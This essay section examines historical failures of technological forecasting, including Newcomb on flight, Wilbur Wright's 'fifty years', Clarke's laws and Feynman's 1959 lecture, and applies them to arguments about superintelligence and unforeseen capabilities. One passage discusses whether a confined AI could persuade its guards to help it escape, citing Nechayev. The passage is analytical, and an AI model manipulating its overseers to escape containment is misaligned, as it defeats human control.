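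Rutherford's caveats partly excuse his remark about moonshine, but Newcomb's don't excuse his claim about flight. Eight weeks after Newcomb's article appeared, the Wrights flew using spruce, muslin, wire and a petrol engine, all known in 1903. Long-distance flights soon followed. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded readers of what Newcomb had claimed to demonstrate.

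The most extreme estimate appeared in a *New York Times* editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, on 9 October 1903. Two days earlier, an aeroplane designed by Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac as soon as it left its launching rail. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to evolve flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. On that basis, the writer estimated that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one to ten million years.

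The figure was a joke, though some people quote it as a forecast. The writer's serious argument was that real materials always depart a little from the plan, and that a flying machine would have to match its plan more closely than any workshop could manage. The writer even allowed that Langley's calculations were probably right. The Wrights began assembling their aeroplane, the Flyer, on the day the editorial appeared.

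### The square-cube argument

Newcomb's main technical objection was that a flying machine's weight grows faster than its wing area as the machine gets larger. If a machine is made twice as large in every dimension, with the same shape and materials, it has 2³ = 8 times the volume, and therefore 8 times the weight, but only 2² = 4 times the wing area, so each square metre of wing must hold up twice as much. He inferred that the first machine to succeed would be the smallest possible one, "the handiwork of a watchmaker", and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He saw the same law in nature, where the series of flying animals ends with the condor, which reportedly has trouble taking off after a heavy meal.

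The arithmetic is correct. To see what follows from it, one needs the formula for the lift on a wing:

L = ½ρv²SC

Here ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the wing area, and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the airflow. A machine flies level when its lift equals its weight. If the weight goes up eightfold and S only fourfold, the larger machine can still fly by going 41% faster, because that doubles v² (√2 is about 1.41) and makes up the missing factor of 2.

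The larger machine needs a stronger engine, because the power required is drag multiplied by speed. If the shape stays the same, drag grows in proportion to weight. A machine that is 8 times as heavy and flies 1.41 times as fast therefore needs 8 × 1.41, or about 11.3, times as much power, which is 41% more per kilogram.

So the law implies a maximum size for any given shape and engine, but that maximum depends on how much power the engine produces for its weight. Newcomb was thinking of steam engines, while petrol engines were improving quickly. Langley's assistant Charles Manly built a petrol engine that produced about 52 horsepower and weighed less than 2 kilograms per horsepower. The Wrights flew with a much cruder engine that weighed about 7 kilograms per horsepower.

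The other gap is the assumption that a machine's shape is fixed. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a designer could get around the law by, in effect, joining many small machines together. Newcomb agreed, and joked in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* that enough hummingbirds could carry an excursion party, but he did not see how anyone could combine their forces. A biplane does this in a modest way by adding a second wing without lengthening the first.

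A large condor weighs about 11 kilograms and has about 1.1 square metres of wing, so each square metre carries 10 kilograms. The Flyer weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot. A condor enlarged to that weight would have only about 11 square metres of wing, and each would have to carry 31 kilograms. The Flyer had 47 square metres of wing, and each carried about 7 kilograms, less than on a real condor.

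Newcomb had thought that a man-carrying machine would need a new metal, so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Aluminium comes close to that weight, but no metal is that stiff at that thickness. The Wrights didn't need one, because their wings were cloth over a wooden frame, stiffened by struts and wires. The Flyer's wings also had less than an eighth of the sheet's area.

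His objection about landing was even less excusable. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints a passage of the 1903 article in which he imagines an aeroplane moving at several hundred feet per second and asks how it could ever stop, since "once he stops he falls a dead mass". The Flyer moved through the air at roughly 45 feet per second. A pilot lands by slowing down just above the ground, with almost no height left to fall, and glider pilots had been doing this since the early 1890s.

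Gwern's *Technology Forecasting* describes the general mistake of treating the failure of one design as proof that a technology is impossible, when only one design has to work. Ruling out the whole technology requires a constraint that covers every design, such as a law of thermodynamics. Newcomb's cube law covered only enlargements of a single design, so it was less general than the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere.

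The same law led Newcomb to a better forecast about airships. Doubling a balloon's dimensions multiplies the weight it can carry by eight but its air resistance by only four, so large airships are more efficient than small ones. He recommended that a skilled naval constructor design one at least 200 feet across and 800 feet long. By the 1930s, German airships of about that length, though narrower, were carrying passengers across the Atlantic.

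### Newcomb's own argument from past surprise

Newcomb also argued from history, starting from the same kind of evidence as the argument from past surprise. He wrote in 1901 that someone trying a century earlier to imagine the wonders of the nineteenth century would probably have listed the flying machine, but would not have listed the steamship, railway, telegraph or telephone. He inferred that progress tends to bypass the goals people have long named and to arrive "along lines that no one can anticipate". He thought flight might be like squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before proving it impossible.

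He even came close to Yudkowsky's idea of strong uncontainability. He asked whether a being that understood the inside of a molecule as well as we understand a steam engine could explain it to us any better than we could explain a ship's engines to a fish.

Newcomb held something like the middle conclusion, applied to the twentieth century instead of to a machine, and it did not help him judge the airplane. He allowed that people might fly one day. In a sentence Today in Science History quotes from his 1903 article, he thought it "quite likely" that the century would discover natural forces to carry people between continents faster than a bird. He expected the solution to be something nobody had conceived of, but it was a better arrangement of things he already knew about. Someone can be right to expect unforeseen inventions and still not know which of the inventions already proposed to rule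 out.

### What the Wrights did, 1900 to 1903

The Wright brothers made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. They studied earlier attempts and decided that the main unsolved problem was control. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, had made about two thousand glides, steering by swinging his body, before he died in a crash in 1896. Percy Pilcher, in Britain, finished a triplane with a petrol engine in 1899. According to Ingenium's *Sorry, but no, the Wright brothers did not really invent the airplane*, he hoped to test it that September in front of possible sponsors. He flew a glider instead, and it broke up and killed him.

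The Wrights took their first full-size glider to Kitty Hawk in 1900 and flew it mostly as a kite. To roll it, they used cables to twist the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and lifted more. A movable surface in front raised or lowered the nose. Their larger glider of 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes swung the wrong way in a turn.

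That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end, and tested as many as 200 model wings in it. Engineers of the time calculated lift with an eighteenth-century constant for air pressure, usually 0.005 in their units. The brothers measured it at about 0.0033, so calculations with the old value overstated lift by about half. They also found that long, narrow wings gave more lift for their drag. Their wings went from 22 feet long and 7 feet wide in 1901 to 32 feet by 5 in 1902.

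The 1902 glider also had a rudder, which the Wrights made movable partway through the season to stop the machine sliding sideways. The pilot could now control all three rotations of an aircraft: roll (tilting to one side), pitch (nose up or down) and yaw (nose left or right). They made more than 700 glides that year. For 1903 they added propellers and a 12-horsepower engine. They designed the propellers as rotating wings, using their wind tunnel data, and their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built the engine in the bicycle shop.

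People who followed this work had good reason to expect success. Octave Chanute, an American engineer who published a history of failed flying machines in 1894, had concluded that once a light enough motor existed, stability would be the main obstacle. He later visited the Wrights' camp and saw them overcome it. Ptak (2020) describes an article of March 1903 by the Austrian writer Raimund Nimführ, who praised how promptly the 1902 glider responded to its rudder. He called it a "very significant advance" and noted that the brothers would need an engine to fly several kilometres. After Langley's accident, a magazine article, *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, called the newspapers' mockery more regrettable than the failure itself and pointed out that no scientist succeeds in every experiment.

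The famous doubters of powered flight were an astronomer, a physicist, a geologist and a newspaper, and none of them built aircraft. Flight differs in this way from atomic energy, where the doubters included the people doing the experiments. The case of flight is a reason to be wary when eminent scientists judge engineering outside their own work, but it gives less reason to distrust specialists.

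Doubts continued after the Wrights flew in public in 1908. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that Newcomb did not share the general impression of great progress. The *Manchester Guardian* saw no practical use for the aeroplane because, it said, the machine flew low enough for any gunner to hit and left its pilot too busy to observe the ground. Pessimists Archive's *Aeroplanes, Airships and Beta Bias* uses the *Guardian* article as an example of comparing an early version of a new technology with a mature version of an old one. A reader replied that airships were hardly mature in 1908 either, and that they remained better for long passenger flights until the late 1930s.

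### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

One insider, Wilbur Wright, did doubt, and he is the strongest example for Ord and Yudkowsky. Both report that he thought flight was fifty years away only two years before he achieved it. The evidence is a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which he admitted having told Orville so in 1901. Luke Muehlhauser's *Overconfident Pessimism* quotes more of the speech, including Wilbur's remark that this proof of his "impotence as a prophet" gave him such a shock that he had distrusted himself ever since.

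Wilbur was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier, and the story made his achievement more impressive. Aird suggests that it might not be a failed forecast, because Wilbur could have made the story up, embellished it unintentionally, or said the words in frustration without meaning them as a prediction. Even if he did mean them, Aird adds, he said them once during years of work and never published them, so we can learn little from them about forecasts that experts make in public. A commenter replied that Aird had confirmed the quotation and offered only speculation against its plain meaning.

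There is some support for the plain meaning. The brothers went home in August 1901 with a glider that produced a third of the lift they expected, so Wilbur had good reason to be gloomy. He also told the story more than once. In a later legal deposition he recalled predicting that men would fly, but not within the brothers' lifetime. Fred Kelly's biography, which Orville authorised, gives the figure as a thousand years. The number changes between tellings, so the figure of fifty years is unreliable, but the repetition makes it less likely that the story was simply made up.

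Aird's third explanation fits best with what Wilbur did next. In September 1901, within a month of leaving Kitty Hawk, he addressed a society of engineers in Chicago. In a passage reprinted in *The Wright Brothers*, he told them that people already knew how to build good enough wings and engines, and that once somebody solved the remaining problems of balance and steering, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He could have believed that balance would take another fifty years, but if he had believed it firmly, he would hardly have spent the autumn building a wind tunnel.

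If the remark expressed a mood, it is weak evidence about forecasts, but it still illustrates Yudkowsky's point about the state of mind behind them. Muehlhauser thinks Wilbur was "zoomed in" on the difficulty, could not see a way through, and took his own ignorance as a sign that flight was far off. The feeling did not last. By March 1903 the brothers had applied for a patent on their control system, and they went back to Kitty Hawk that autumn expecting to fly. Like Fermi's team measuring k in Chicago, they could tell from their numbers that they were close.

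### Birds as an existence proof

Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, so the serious claim of impossibility was always about machines that carry people. Both sides argued it from birds. Thomas Edison had watched a large bird in Florida, probably a vulture, float for an hour without visibly moving its wings. He told the airship pilot Alberto Santos-Dumont that God had given the bird a machine to fly with and a very small brain to direct it, and had given man a much larger brain. LeConte and Newcomb inferred a weight limit from birds, because no flying bird was as heavy as a man.

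In 1901 Newcomb predicted that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect. By then there was better evidence than birds that larger flying machines were possible. In May 1896 an unpiloted steam-powered model of Langley's, weighing about 25 pounds, had flown more than half a mile over the Potomac near Washington, where Newcomb lived. Bell watched the flight and published an account of it. Lilienthal's glides had also shown that wings could support a man. The remaining problem was to put an engine and a person on the same machine and keep it under control.

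The Flyer was an avoidable possibility surprise for LeConte and at most a timing surprise for Chanute. It was not a surprise in kind, since people had wanted to fly since the story of Icarus. Some kinds of flight that people imagined still don't exist. Newcomb imagined a Bostonian taking his wings from the vestibule and flying to New York, and the nearest thing to that, the Bell Rocket Belt of the 1960s, stayed up for about twenty seconds.

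The mistake about the weight limit bears more directly on superintelligence than the mistaken dates do. Human brains show that general intelligence is possible up to a certain level, as condors show that flight is possible up to a certain weight. LeConte inferred that nature had stopped where physics required it to stop. But birds also face limits that have nothing to do with aerodynamics, since they have to grow from eggs, feed themselves and take off with muscles. The human brain has similar limits, such as the energy it can use and the size of a skull at birth, so the fact that evolution stopped there is poor evidence that nothing cleverer can exist. A cleverer machine wouldn't necessarily have powers nobody has imagined, though. The Wrights would have recognised a Boeing 747 as an aeroplane, even though it weighs about a thousand times as much as the Flyer.

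### Felin and Holweg's use of the case

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg use the Wrights to argue for the limits of AI. They hold that AI systems which learn from data predict from what people have already recorded, whereas people can form a belief that the evidence does not yet support, work out what would have to be true for it to work, and then produce the evidence. They argue that the data in the late nineteenth century suggested humans could not fly, since heavy birds did not fly, would-be aviators kept crashing, and eminent scientists had explained why flight was impossible. A system that followed those data would have reached the same conclusion as the scientists. The Wrights had a theory of the problem, which they divided into lift, propulsion and steering, and they used it to decide which experiments to do.

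This account describes the brothers' method well, but it makes the evidence of the time look more one-sided than it was. The record by 1903 included Langley's models, Lilienthal's glides and Chanute's book, and a careful reader would have given them more weight than Kelvin's letter. We don't know whether a language model would have done the same. A fair test would be to train one only on texts from before 1903 and ask it. The brothers' confidence also grew as their measurements improved, so the case does not show that belief prevailed over data.

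AI results from 2026 count against the stronger claim that AI cannot get beyond what people have already worked out. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The following month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

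Felin and Holweg could answer that a computer can check each step of a mathematical proof, so a system can discover that it is wrong without testing anything outside the machine. The Wrights could not find their error by reasoning from the published figures, because those figures contributed to it. They had to suspect the figures and then build an instrument to measure the air themselves. This is a better reply than saying that people had posed both problems long before and that Alpöge supplied some of the direction, because people had also posed the problem of flight long before the Wrights, who had Chanute's advice and Lilienthal's tables.

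## Clarke's third law and the inventions nobody expected

People had wanted atomic energy and flight long before anyone achieved them, so neither was an unknown unknown. The middle conclusion, about capabilities no one has foreseen, needs examples that nobody had named as goals. Arthur C. Clarke, the British science fiction writer, collected some in *Profiles of the Future*, a 1962 book of essays. He is better known for his third law, "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic", which people quote in arguments about aliens and superintelligence.

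### Where the laws come from

Many sources date the third law to 1962, but the first edition of *Profiles of the Future* does not contain it. The biologist Jerry Coyne went to a library to check and found the right chapter without the sentence (*Crowdsourcing Clarke's Third Law*, Why Evolution Is True, 2014). His readers traced it to a letter in *Science* on 19 January 1968, headed "Clarke's Third Law on UFO's". Clarke wrote there that interstellar travel should be fairly simple within two or three centuries of controlled fusion, and that the real mystery was the lack of genuine UFOs. *Clarke's Laws (UNCLASSIFIED)* (Prucher, 2009) mentions a lecture of May 1967, printed in 1972, as a possible earlier source. Clarke added the law to *Profiles of the Future* in a footnote to the 1973 edition, saying that three laws had been enough for Newton.

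Clarke's first law, which was in the book from the start, holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible, and very probably wrong to call something impossible. The second law says that the only way to find the limits of the possible is to go a little beyond them. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* (2016), the French translation was the first to call the second one a law.

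Clarke's first law is stronger than the modest conclusion that we shouldn't rely on an expert's "impossible", since it implies that we should bet against it. Clarke supports the law with examples but doesn't count how often such experts were right, and he makes at least one exception himself, calling perpetual motion a "wild-and-woolly dream". Isaac Asimov proposed another exception in 1977, for ideas that the public takes up with great fervour and elderly scientists denounce. In those cases, he thought, the scientists are probably right.

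Yudkowsky and Soares quote Clarke's first law in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book, but add conditions that make it easier to defend. The task must be concrete, physics must permit it, and any method of doing it must count. Even then, they say only that there is "often some way to succeed", and they grant that sceptics are often right that a technology is further off than enthusiasts think.

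### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Clarke sorted failed predictions into failures of nerve and failures of imagination, in a passage that Arsov (2025) reproduces at length in *Quotes* from the 1999 edition. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the most important facts are still undiscovered, and the forecaster does not allow that they might exist.

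Most of Clarke's failures of nerve concern rockets. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton tried to prove that nobody could send a projectile to the moon. Escaping the earth's gravity takes a speed of 7 miles (11 kilometres) per second, and each gram moving that fast has about 15,000 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500 calories per gram, so Bickerton concluded that it could not even lift itself. His figures are right, but the fuel does not have to escape. A rocket burns nearly all of it close to the earth, so ten grams of explosive could in principle supply the energy for one gram of payload. The weight of the rocket makes the real ratio much worse, but a Soviet probe hit the moon in 1959.

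In a book on rockets, P. E. Cleator, who founded the British Interplanetary Society, asked sceptics to remember that people had once called flight impossible. The astronomer Richard Woolley reviewed the book in *Nature* in 1936 and answered that the analogy "may be misleading, and we believe it to be so in this case". Twenty years later he called space travel "utter bilge", and Sputnik went up the following year. Cleator was right about rockets, but the inventor of a perpetual motion machine could have made the same argument. The better reason to believe Cleator was that Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth had already published the equations for rocket flight.

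Some failures of nerve were really decisions not to build something. Vannevar Bush's 1945 forecast about long-range rockets, for example, was partly about what his own country would choose to do. Bush, who had run America's wartime research, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb would be impossible for many years. Anyone who knew that the bomb weighed five tons could calculate that the rocket would have to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2. By Clarke's account, the Americans saw that figure and shelved long-range rockets for nearly five years, while the Soviet Union built one.

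Clarke's main example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who tried in 1835 to define the limits of science. Comte wrote that astronomers could measure the distances and motions of the heavenly bodies, but "we can never know anything of their chemical or mineralogical structure". The spectroscope proved him wrong. Each chemical element absorbs light of particular colours, so an element in a star's outer layers leaves its own pattern of dark lines in the star's light, which a chemist can match to one measured in a laboratory. Clarke says nobody could have imagined such an instrument. But Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of these lines in sunlight about twenty years before Comte wrote, though nobody yet knew what they meant. Even this case therefore lies somewhere between Clarke's two classes.

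### The expected and the unexpected

Clarke also made two lists of sixteen entries each. The first contained things that, to his knowledge, nobody had foreseen much in advance, including photography, sound recording, X-rays, nuclear energy, lasers, carbon dating and a way to find out what stars are made of. The second contained ideas that were hundreds or thousands of years old. Some of these had come true, such as submarines, cars and telephones, and others were fantasies, such as telepathy, immortality and conversation with the dead.

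The two columns are not comparable samples. About half of the expected things still don't exist. All of the unexpected ones exist, because nobody can list impossible things that no one ever thought of.

X-rays are arguably the best example of a kind surprise. Wilhelm Röntgen came across them in 1895 while experimenting with electrical discharges in glass tubes. Clarke slightly overstates the surprise when he says that even the most daring prophet had never suggested looking inside a living body. In Greek myth the Argonaut Lynceus could see through the ground, and surgeons had long wanted to find bullets without cutting. But before 1895 no physicist or doctor was trying to make rays that would pass through flesh and stop at bone.

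The discovery of what stars are made of was not a kind surprise, because Comte had already raised the question when he said it could never be answered. It was a possibility surprise for anyone who agreed with him, and the use of the spectroscope made it a method surprise as well.

Nuclear energy looks out of place in Clarke's column of unexpected inventions, since Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. Clarke's choice makes sense only if the surprise dates from 1896, when Becquerel discovered radioactivity. *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints a passage in which Clarke imagines telling a scientist of about 1890 that two pieces of metal, brought together suddenly, will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist replies that energy has to come from some definite source, such as a chemical reaction or a coiled spring, and that no such source could supply that much.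 He reasons correctly from an incomplete list of sources. The existence of this new kind of energy source was a surprise only briefly, because Soddy was warning of a storehouse of explosives by 1903.

Spaceships, which Clarke listed among the expected inventions, were a possibility surprise for Bickerton and a timing surprise for Clarke himself. In a novel he wrote in 1947, Clarke set the first moon landing in 1978. Most people thought that date was wildly optimistic, but the landing happened in 1969.

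Transmutation, the alchemists' dream of turning one element into another, was a possibility surprise for chemists. By the nineteenth century they had good evidence that no chemical process could do it, and none can. But in 1901 Rutherford and Soddy found that thorium was turning into another element by itself. Nobody had considered that route, so transmutation was also a method surprise.

Clarke lists the telephone as expected, but in 1901 Newcomb used it as an example of something that nobody a century earlier would have thought of. Both descriptions fit, because people had long wished to speak to someone far away, but nobody in 1801 was planning to send a voice along a wire. The goal was old and only the means were new, so the telephone was a method surprise. Several of Clarke's unexpected inventions were method surprises too, such as photography, since people had always wanted to keep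 a likeness. Others, such as relativity and the ionosphere, are facts about nature, not capabilities. Clarke's list therefore gives some support to the middle conclusion, but much less than its length suggests.

### What the third law implies

Clarke's case for the third law rests on a thought experiment. He thinks Archimedes, Leonardo, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin would soon see how a diesel engine or a helicopter worked if somebody showed them one. But however clever they were, he thinks they would not understand a computer or a nuclear reactor, because they had no concept of electrons or fission. Complexity is not the obstacle, since an early atomic bomb did little more than drive two pieces of metal together.

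This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of strong uncontainability, in which an agent's best strategies depend on facts we don't know. However, the only thing Archimedes wouldn't understand is how the bomb works. He would recognise a ruined city and know why somebody might want to destroy a city.

The law describes an observer's ignorance. A person cannot tell a technology from magic if it is far enough ahead of what they know. This doesn't mean that whatever looks like magic is advanced technology, since a card trick looks like magic too. Nor does it mean that technology will one day achieve every feat that now seems magical. The law gives no reason to expect telepathy or conversation with the dead, for example.

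The law also sets no lower bound on what a future technology can do, because a device can be hard to understand without doing much. A quartz watch only tells the time, but it would baffle a Roman engineer, who knew nothing of electricity or vibrating crystals.

The word "sufficiently" makes the law almost impossible to refute. If an observer understands a device, a defender of the law can say the device was not advanced enough. SF Encyclopedia credits Barry Gehm with a joke that makes the same point: "Any technology distinguishable from magic is insufficiently advanced." Big Think describes how people use the law in arguments about UFOs, answering every objection that something is impossible by saying the aliens' technology is too advanced for us to judge.

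Clarke gave better evidence of how foresight fails when he described foreseeing how much text a device could store but not what people could do with it. In 1999 he wrote that if somebody had told him in 1962 about a book-sized object that would hold a whole library, he would have believed it. But if they had added that he could instantly find any word in it and display it in dozens of typefaces, he would have protested that no imaginable technology could do that.

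### Newton and the iPhone

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, used the third law to argue against people who fear AGI. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he imagines bringing Isaac Newton from the late seventeenth century to the present and handing him an iPhone. The phone shows him a film of the English countryside, plays church music he knows, and displays his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton had explained how white light is made of colours, but Brooks thinks Newton could not begin to explain the phone. Newton had never managed to separate chemistry from alchemy, and he lived a century before Michael Faraday was born, whose work on electricity would have helped.

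Newton then learns that the phone can also take pictures, do arithmetic very quickly, count his steps and let him talk to people anywhere in the world. Brooks asks what else Newton might suppose it could do. He might expect it to work for ever, as a prism does, and not realise that it needs charging. Because it gives light without fire, he might think it could perhaps also turn lead into gold.

Brooks thinks we are in Newton's position with any imagined technology that is far enough from our own. We don't know its limits, so nobody can refute claims about it. When he doubts the dangers of AGI, people tell him that he does not understand how powerful it will be. "That is not an argument," he writes. Nobody knows AGI's properties, so in debate people treat it as "powerful without limit", but he says nothing in the universe is without limit. He calls this reasoning faith-based.

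He is right about that reply. If someone would believe in a machine's unlimited powers whatever the evidence, no evidence supports that belief.

Newton could also have underestimated the phone. After seeing the film and hearing the music, he might have decided that it was a very good magic lantern with a music box inside, and missed that it could also do arithmetic, take pictures and make calls to other continents. His ignorance was no better reason for a low estimate than for a high one. In the same way, Brooks's objection refutes the argument that AGI could do a particular thing because it is beyond our understanding, but it doesn't support the claim that AGI could not do it.

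Newton knew that nothing can push itself upwards without pushing something else down, so he could safely have bet that the phone would not rise off the table unaided. He could not have ruled out a phone that never needed charging, because nobody had yet discovered the conservation of energy. His worst guess, that the phone could turn lead into gold, would have been wrong, though the feat itself is possible. Physicists have since done it in particle accelerators, in quantities far too small to see.

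### Arguing from exceptional people

A 2025 essay by the blogger Expertium, *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, takes a more promising approach. It grants that no amount of intelligence can break the laws of physics, but argues that some people already do things most others would call impossible. Trevor Rainbolt has identified Indonesia from a photograph of nothing but blue sky. Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet after twenty minutes in a helicopter, with the right number of floors and windows. Magnus Carlsen has played ten blindfold chess games at once. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers over the phone to surrender, and the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran his business from prison.

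This argument sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, unlike the third law. Each feat proves that such a thing is possible, so a superintelligence should be able to match most of them.

Some readers of the essay objected that the Rainbolt video shows only his best guesses, and that he has practised intensively. Guzmán had a brother running the cartel and associates bringing in suitcases of cash for bribes, and a confined AI would have neither. Surrounded robbers often do best to surrender anyway. One reader offered a better case than Guzmán's, the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev, who persuaded his prison guards to help him contact a terrorist group outside. Others objected that each feat belongs to a narrow specialist, and that a camera can already do what Wiltshire did. The reply was that a machine might have all these skills at once and could copy itself.

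These objections weaken particular examples more than the general point that people underestimate what is possible with skills they already know about. But no one in the essay does a new kind of thing. Identifying where a photograph was taken and persuading a guard are both familiar goals, so the essay is relevant to whether human defences would hold but provides little evidence about unforeseen capabilities.

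### What a scientist of 1850 could have known

Yudkowsky and Soares write in their supplement that a scientist in 1850 would have had great trouble guessing the inventions of the next hundred years, but would not have been "totally helpless". Scientists have foreseen some inventions decades or centuries ahead, when they could reason about the technology before engineers could build it.

The supplement's main example is the computer. Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of an automatic calculating machine by the 1820s and later designed a programmable one. The government gave him £17,000, but he never finished a full machine, and Clarke blames the crude engineering of the time. When ministers asked the Astronomer Royal in 1842 what the invention was worth, he answered "worthless". A dozen years after Babbage's death, a biographer wrote that his engine would doubtless remain a theoretical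 possibility for ever. But even in 1850, a scientist who had read Babbage's plans would have had good reason to think that such a machine might eventually be built.

Clarke also praises the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, who imagined ships without rowers, chariots without animals, and flying machines. Clarke says that everything in Bacon's passage has come true, but Bacon's flying machine had artificial wings that beat the air like a bird's, and nobody travels that way today. Bacon had no calculations, so he could not tell which of his ideas would work as he described them.

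In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), a lecture given in December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman asked how small people could make writing and machines. He began by calculating whether the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* could fit on the head of a pin. A pinhead enlarged 25,000 times in diameter has the area of all the encyclopaedia's pages, so the print would have to shrink by the same factor. The smallest dots in its pictures would then be 8 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, or about 32 atoms. That is still big enough to make a dot, and the print would have been legible under an electron microscope of the time.

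Next he replaced the print with a code. He supposed that the world had 24 million books, each as long as a volume of the encyclopaedia, and estimated that they contained 10¹⁵ bits of information. To be cautious, he considered a block of 5 × 5 × 5 atoms for each bit. A cube made of 10¹⁵ such blocks has 100,000 blocks along each edge, which is 500,000 atoms. Atoms in a metal are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so the edge is:

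500,000 × 0.25 nanometres = 0.125 millimetres

That is a two-hundredth of an inch, about the smallest speck of dust that a person can see.

Feynman admitted that he did not know how to build this, but he argued that the known laws of physics allow it. Anti-gravity, by contrast, would be possible only "if the laws are not what we think". He also had an existence proof in DNA, which uses only about 50 atoms for each bit. We can establish that a capability is possible by reasoning this way, but not by citing Clarke's third law.

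Storage has still not reached Feynman's density. Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) describes a 332-layer memory chip that holds 37.6 billion bits per square millimetre. At that density, his 10¹⁵ bits would need about 26,600 square millimetres of chip. If the chips were a twentieth of a millimetre thick, they would stack into a cube 11 millimetres across, roughly 650,000 times the volume of Feynman's speck.

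The real gap is nearly six orders of magnitude, but Yudkowsky and Soares credit Feynman with coming within three orders of magnitude of what engineers would achieve. They write that the storage element in a two-terabyte memory card is 0.6 millimetres on each side. That cannot be right, because the card's 17.6 trillion bits would take up about 470 square millimetres even at the density of Kioxia's chip.

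Laboratory work gives Feynman better support. One layer of his cube would hold 0.64 bits per square nanometre. *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory* (Kalff, 2016) reports a memory that stores 8,000 bits as the positions of missing chlorine atoms on copper, at 502 terabits per square inch, or about 0.78 bits per square nanometre. *Detecting and Directing Single Molecule Binding Events on H-Si(100)* (2019) describes a 24-bit memory on silicon at 1.36 bits per square nanometre. Both memories were tiny and worked only in extreme cold. Each also had just one layer, whereas a device reading Feynman's cube would have to reach the bits inside it. His density is physically possible, but nobody has made it practical in 67 years.

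His remarks on the electron microscope show how to treat a proof of impossibility. Theorems said that lenses of the usual kind had reached their limit. Feynman replied that "in every theorem there are assumptions" and asked why the lens's field had to be symmetrical. According to Optics & Photonics News' *Still Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, microscopists later dropped that assumption, and by 2018 a team at Cornell could see details of 0.39 ångströms, against about 10 in 1959. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre.)

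The lecture was a poor guide to timing, because calculations of what physics allows cannot show which of two possible things will come first. Feynman offered $1,000 for a working electric motor that would fit in a cube a sixty-fourth of an inch across, and the engineer William McLellan built one within a year. Nobody met Feynman's second challenge, to write at 1/25,000 of normal size, until 1985.

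Feynman's foresight is also subject to a selection effect. Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, asks whether people have read the lecture back into the history of the field, and compares one way of doing so to finding fulfilled prophecies in Nostradamus. One attendee recalled that most of the audience thought Feynman was trying to be funny, and scientists seldom cited the lecture until nanotechnology took off decades later. We remember it because it came out well. To estimate how often such forecasts succeed, we would need to count the forgotten ones too. This selection effect doesn't change whether Feynman's arithmetic was correct.

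Feynman did not mention the laser in his 1959 lecture, and Theodore Maiman built the first one less than five months later. Clarke listed lasers among the unexpected inventions, but Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had published the principle in 1958. Even when Feynman left out an invention, other people may already have been working on it.

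## The air conditioner example and whether today's physics leaves room for surprises

Feynman could work out what future engineers might build because he already knew the laws their machines would obey. Eliezer Yudkowsky's air conditioner example is about people who don't know the laws. Someone from the tenth century (the eleventh, in some tellings) wants to cool a house. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) supposes that this person could see why running cold river water over nearby surfaces would help. But given only a drawing of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation, the person would have no reason to expect it to work.

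### What the drawing leaves out

An air conditioner absorbs heat indoors by boiling a liquid and releases it outdoors by condensing the vapour. A liquid's boiling point rises with pressure, which is why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. One common refrigerant, R-134a, boils at about 5 °C under 3.5 atmospheres and at about 46 °C under 12.

Indoors, the refrigerant is at the low pressure, so it boils at 5 °C and draws heat from the warmer air. A compressor squeezes the vapour to the high pressure and pushes it through pipes outside. There it condenses at 46 °C, so it can give up its heat even when the outside air is 35 °C. The liquid passes back through a narrow valve, its pressure falls, and part of it evaporates, chilling the rest. Circulating a kilogram of refrigerant a minute removes a little over two kilowatts of heat, about as much as twenty people give off sitting still.

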